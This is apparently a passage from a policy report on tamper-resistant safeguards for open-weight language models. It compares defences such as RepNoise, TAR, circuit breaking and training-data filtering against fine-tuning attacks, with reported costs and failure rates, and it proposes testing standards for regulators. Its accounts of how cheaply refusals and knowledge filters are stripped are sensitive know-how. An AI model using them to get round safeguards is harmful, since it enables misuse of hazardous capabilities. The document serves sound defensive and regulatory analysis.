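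A model trained to refuse to explain something still has the explanation in its weights, and because ordinary refusals are shallow, training on ten examples can be enough to bring it out. If the model never learned the explanation, ten examples teach it only what they contain. To teach the model the rest, an attacker has to find the scientific literature and train the model on it.

| Defence | Model | Developers' own test | Reported result | Cost in ability |
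|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing model | Very small language model | Up to 1,000 steps | Blocked task no easier than for an untrained model | Intended task kept |
| RepNoise | Llama 2, 7 billion | Up to 10,000 harmful examples | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | 1 point on MMLU |
| TAR, biology | Llama 3, 8 billion | 26 attacks, mostly 500 steps | Hazardous knowledge 28.1% before, 35.2% after | 12.6 points on other subjects |
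| Filtered training text | New models, 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance | None observed |

The RepNoise and TAR results are the ones that failed under modest changes to the test.

Even the filtering result looks less impressive when measured in money rather than training steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at around $200, the same as the budget used to strip the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model. Unlike the Llama 2 attack, this one fell short of its goal, since the model had not fully recovered the filtered knowledge. Nobody has shown how much more full recovery would take, or what the attack would cost on a model a hundred times larger. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether collecting the training material would delay an attacker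 for long.

The evidence supports calling the vulnerability of released safeguards "inherent" fairly well for refusals, where no published defence has survived determined outside testing, but less well for limits on a model's specialised scientific knowledge.

### Where missing knowledge stops helping

A model can use information in its prompt even if it did not learn that information in training. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But when the team also fine-tuned the models, every defence it tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

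This is a serious gap now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien's team replies that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model adds little. That is partly true, though a novice may need the paper explained. Casper and colleagues point out, in favour of filtering, that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that knows nothing about virology may also be bad at finding the right paper. Nobody appears to have tested this on a large model.

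The results from real products are mixed as well. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering OpenAI tried in its tests of gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that such results depend on details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. O'Brien's models were small and weak by commercial standards. The team also measured knowledge with exam questions, many of which a model can answer by spotting patterns. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the full set, so the team removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

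Filtering training data helps least against abilities that have both good and harmful uses. A developer can leave out most papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good assistant, but it cannot leave out programming, and someone who can find and fix a flaw in a browser knows most of what is needed to exploit it. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues cite, was titled "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model gained its hacking ability as it learned to program. Fraud presents the same problem, because a scam letter takes only ordinary writing skill. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole scientific fields seems to build more durable safeguards, while filtering for simple tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, does not.

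The strongest evidence for a durable safeguard concerns biology, so at least for now the best available defence does not cover hacking, where the recent evidence of danger from open models is strongest. The defence is more relevant for anyone who worries most about pandemics.

A newer method might help with abilities that have both helpful and harmful uses. Tse and colleagues describe work from July 2026 in which researchers steered selected abilities into separate parts of a model during pretraining, so that a developer could withhold those parts at release. The method has worked only at small scale so far, and developers would still have to draw a line between defensive and offensive programming.

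### What a regulator could ask for

By 2026, developers of defences still reported more resistance to tampering than outsiders could confirm. They often reported resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defences, the best of those applied after pretraining lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can use many examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's unsupported claim that its safeguards are tamper-resistant.

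Qi's team suggests a better model, taken from the testing of household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not promise that nobody can open the safe. A comparable claim for an AI model would name the attacker's budget, data and methods, and then report what happened. Drawing on the ways in which earlier claims failed, a regulator could require:

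- attacks by outside testers who know how the defence works and are free to design attacks against it;
- many runs with different random starting points, training programs and settings, with the worst result reported alongside the average;
- costs in money, computing and training text as well as steps, since a step can be cheap;
- methods other than fine-tuning, such as deleting parts of the network, merging it with another model or editing its internal state while it runs;
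- a test in which the attacker gives the model relevant documents;
- scores for ordinary abilities before and after the defence, to show what it cost.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights to bypass its safeguards, because altering the prompt or the model's internal state takes far fewer resources. A certificate that covered only fine-tuning would not protect against these methods.

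Repeated test runs matter because attackers can also try more than once. If a defence fails in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, someone who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of breaking it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The comparison with a safe also overstates how well a model's safeguards protect it. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful when a guard may walk in, but nobody interrupts a person working on downloaded weights, and after one success that person can share the model without its safeguards with everyone. The rating would have to exceed the resources of the most capable attacker the regulator worries about, a far higher standard than delaying a typical one.

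The EU's Code of Practice already expects safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, and a rating of this kind would make that expectation measurable. A developer could also avoid the question by showing that its model is harmless without safeguards. Tse and colleagues take this route for the lowest of their three risk levels, where they would allow full release if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". They consider it necessary to test the worst that hostile fine-tuning could produce before an open-weight release. They also want any estimate that relies on safeguards to carry a wider margin of uncertainty than it would for a closed model. These rules are sensible, and following them does not require a reliable defence.

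### What developers report using

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and GLM-4.5. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 reports spent no more than three sentences on it, and some of the six described choosing examples for later safety training rather than filtering the pretraining text. The DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 reports mentioned neither method. Companies may do more than they report, but outsiders cannot check a safeguard that the developer has not described.

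Reports on image and video generators were no more detailed. Only the FLUX and Wan reports mentioned selecting data for safety, in a few sentences each. The report on the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the model used to make much of the documented abuse imagery, did not mention it.

The survey stops in October 2025, before the strongest open models of 2026 were released. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, now call filtering training text one of the most durable defences available and recommend combining it with others. Their account of GLM-5.3 covers the order in which outsiders got access to the model but does not describe any such filtering.

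Developers have little commercial reason to make safeguards more durable. TAR would make a model noticeably worse than its competitors. Filtering costs little, but developers may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run, and a strict filter also removes harmless science that paying customers might want. A durable safeguard mostly benefits the public, and that benefit shrinks if another company releases an equally capable model without one.
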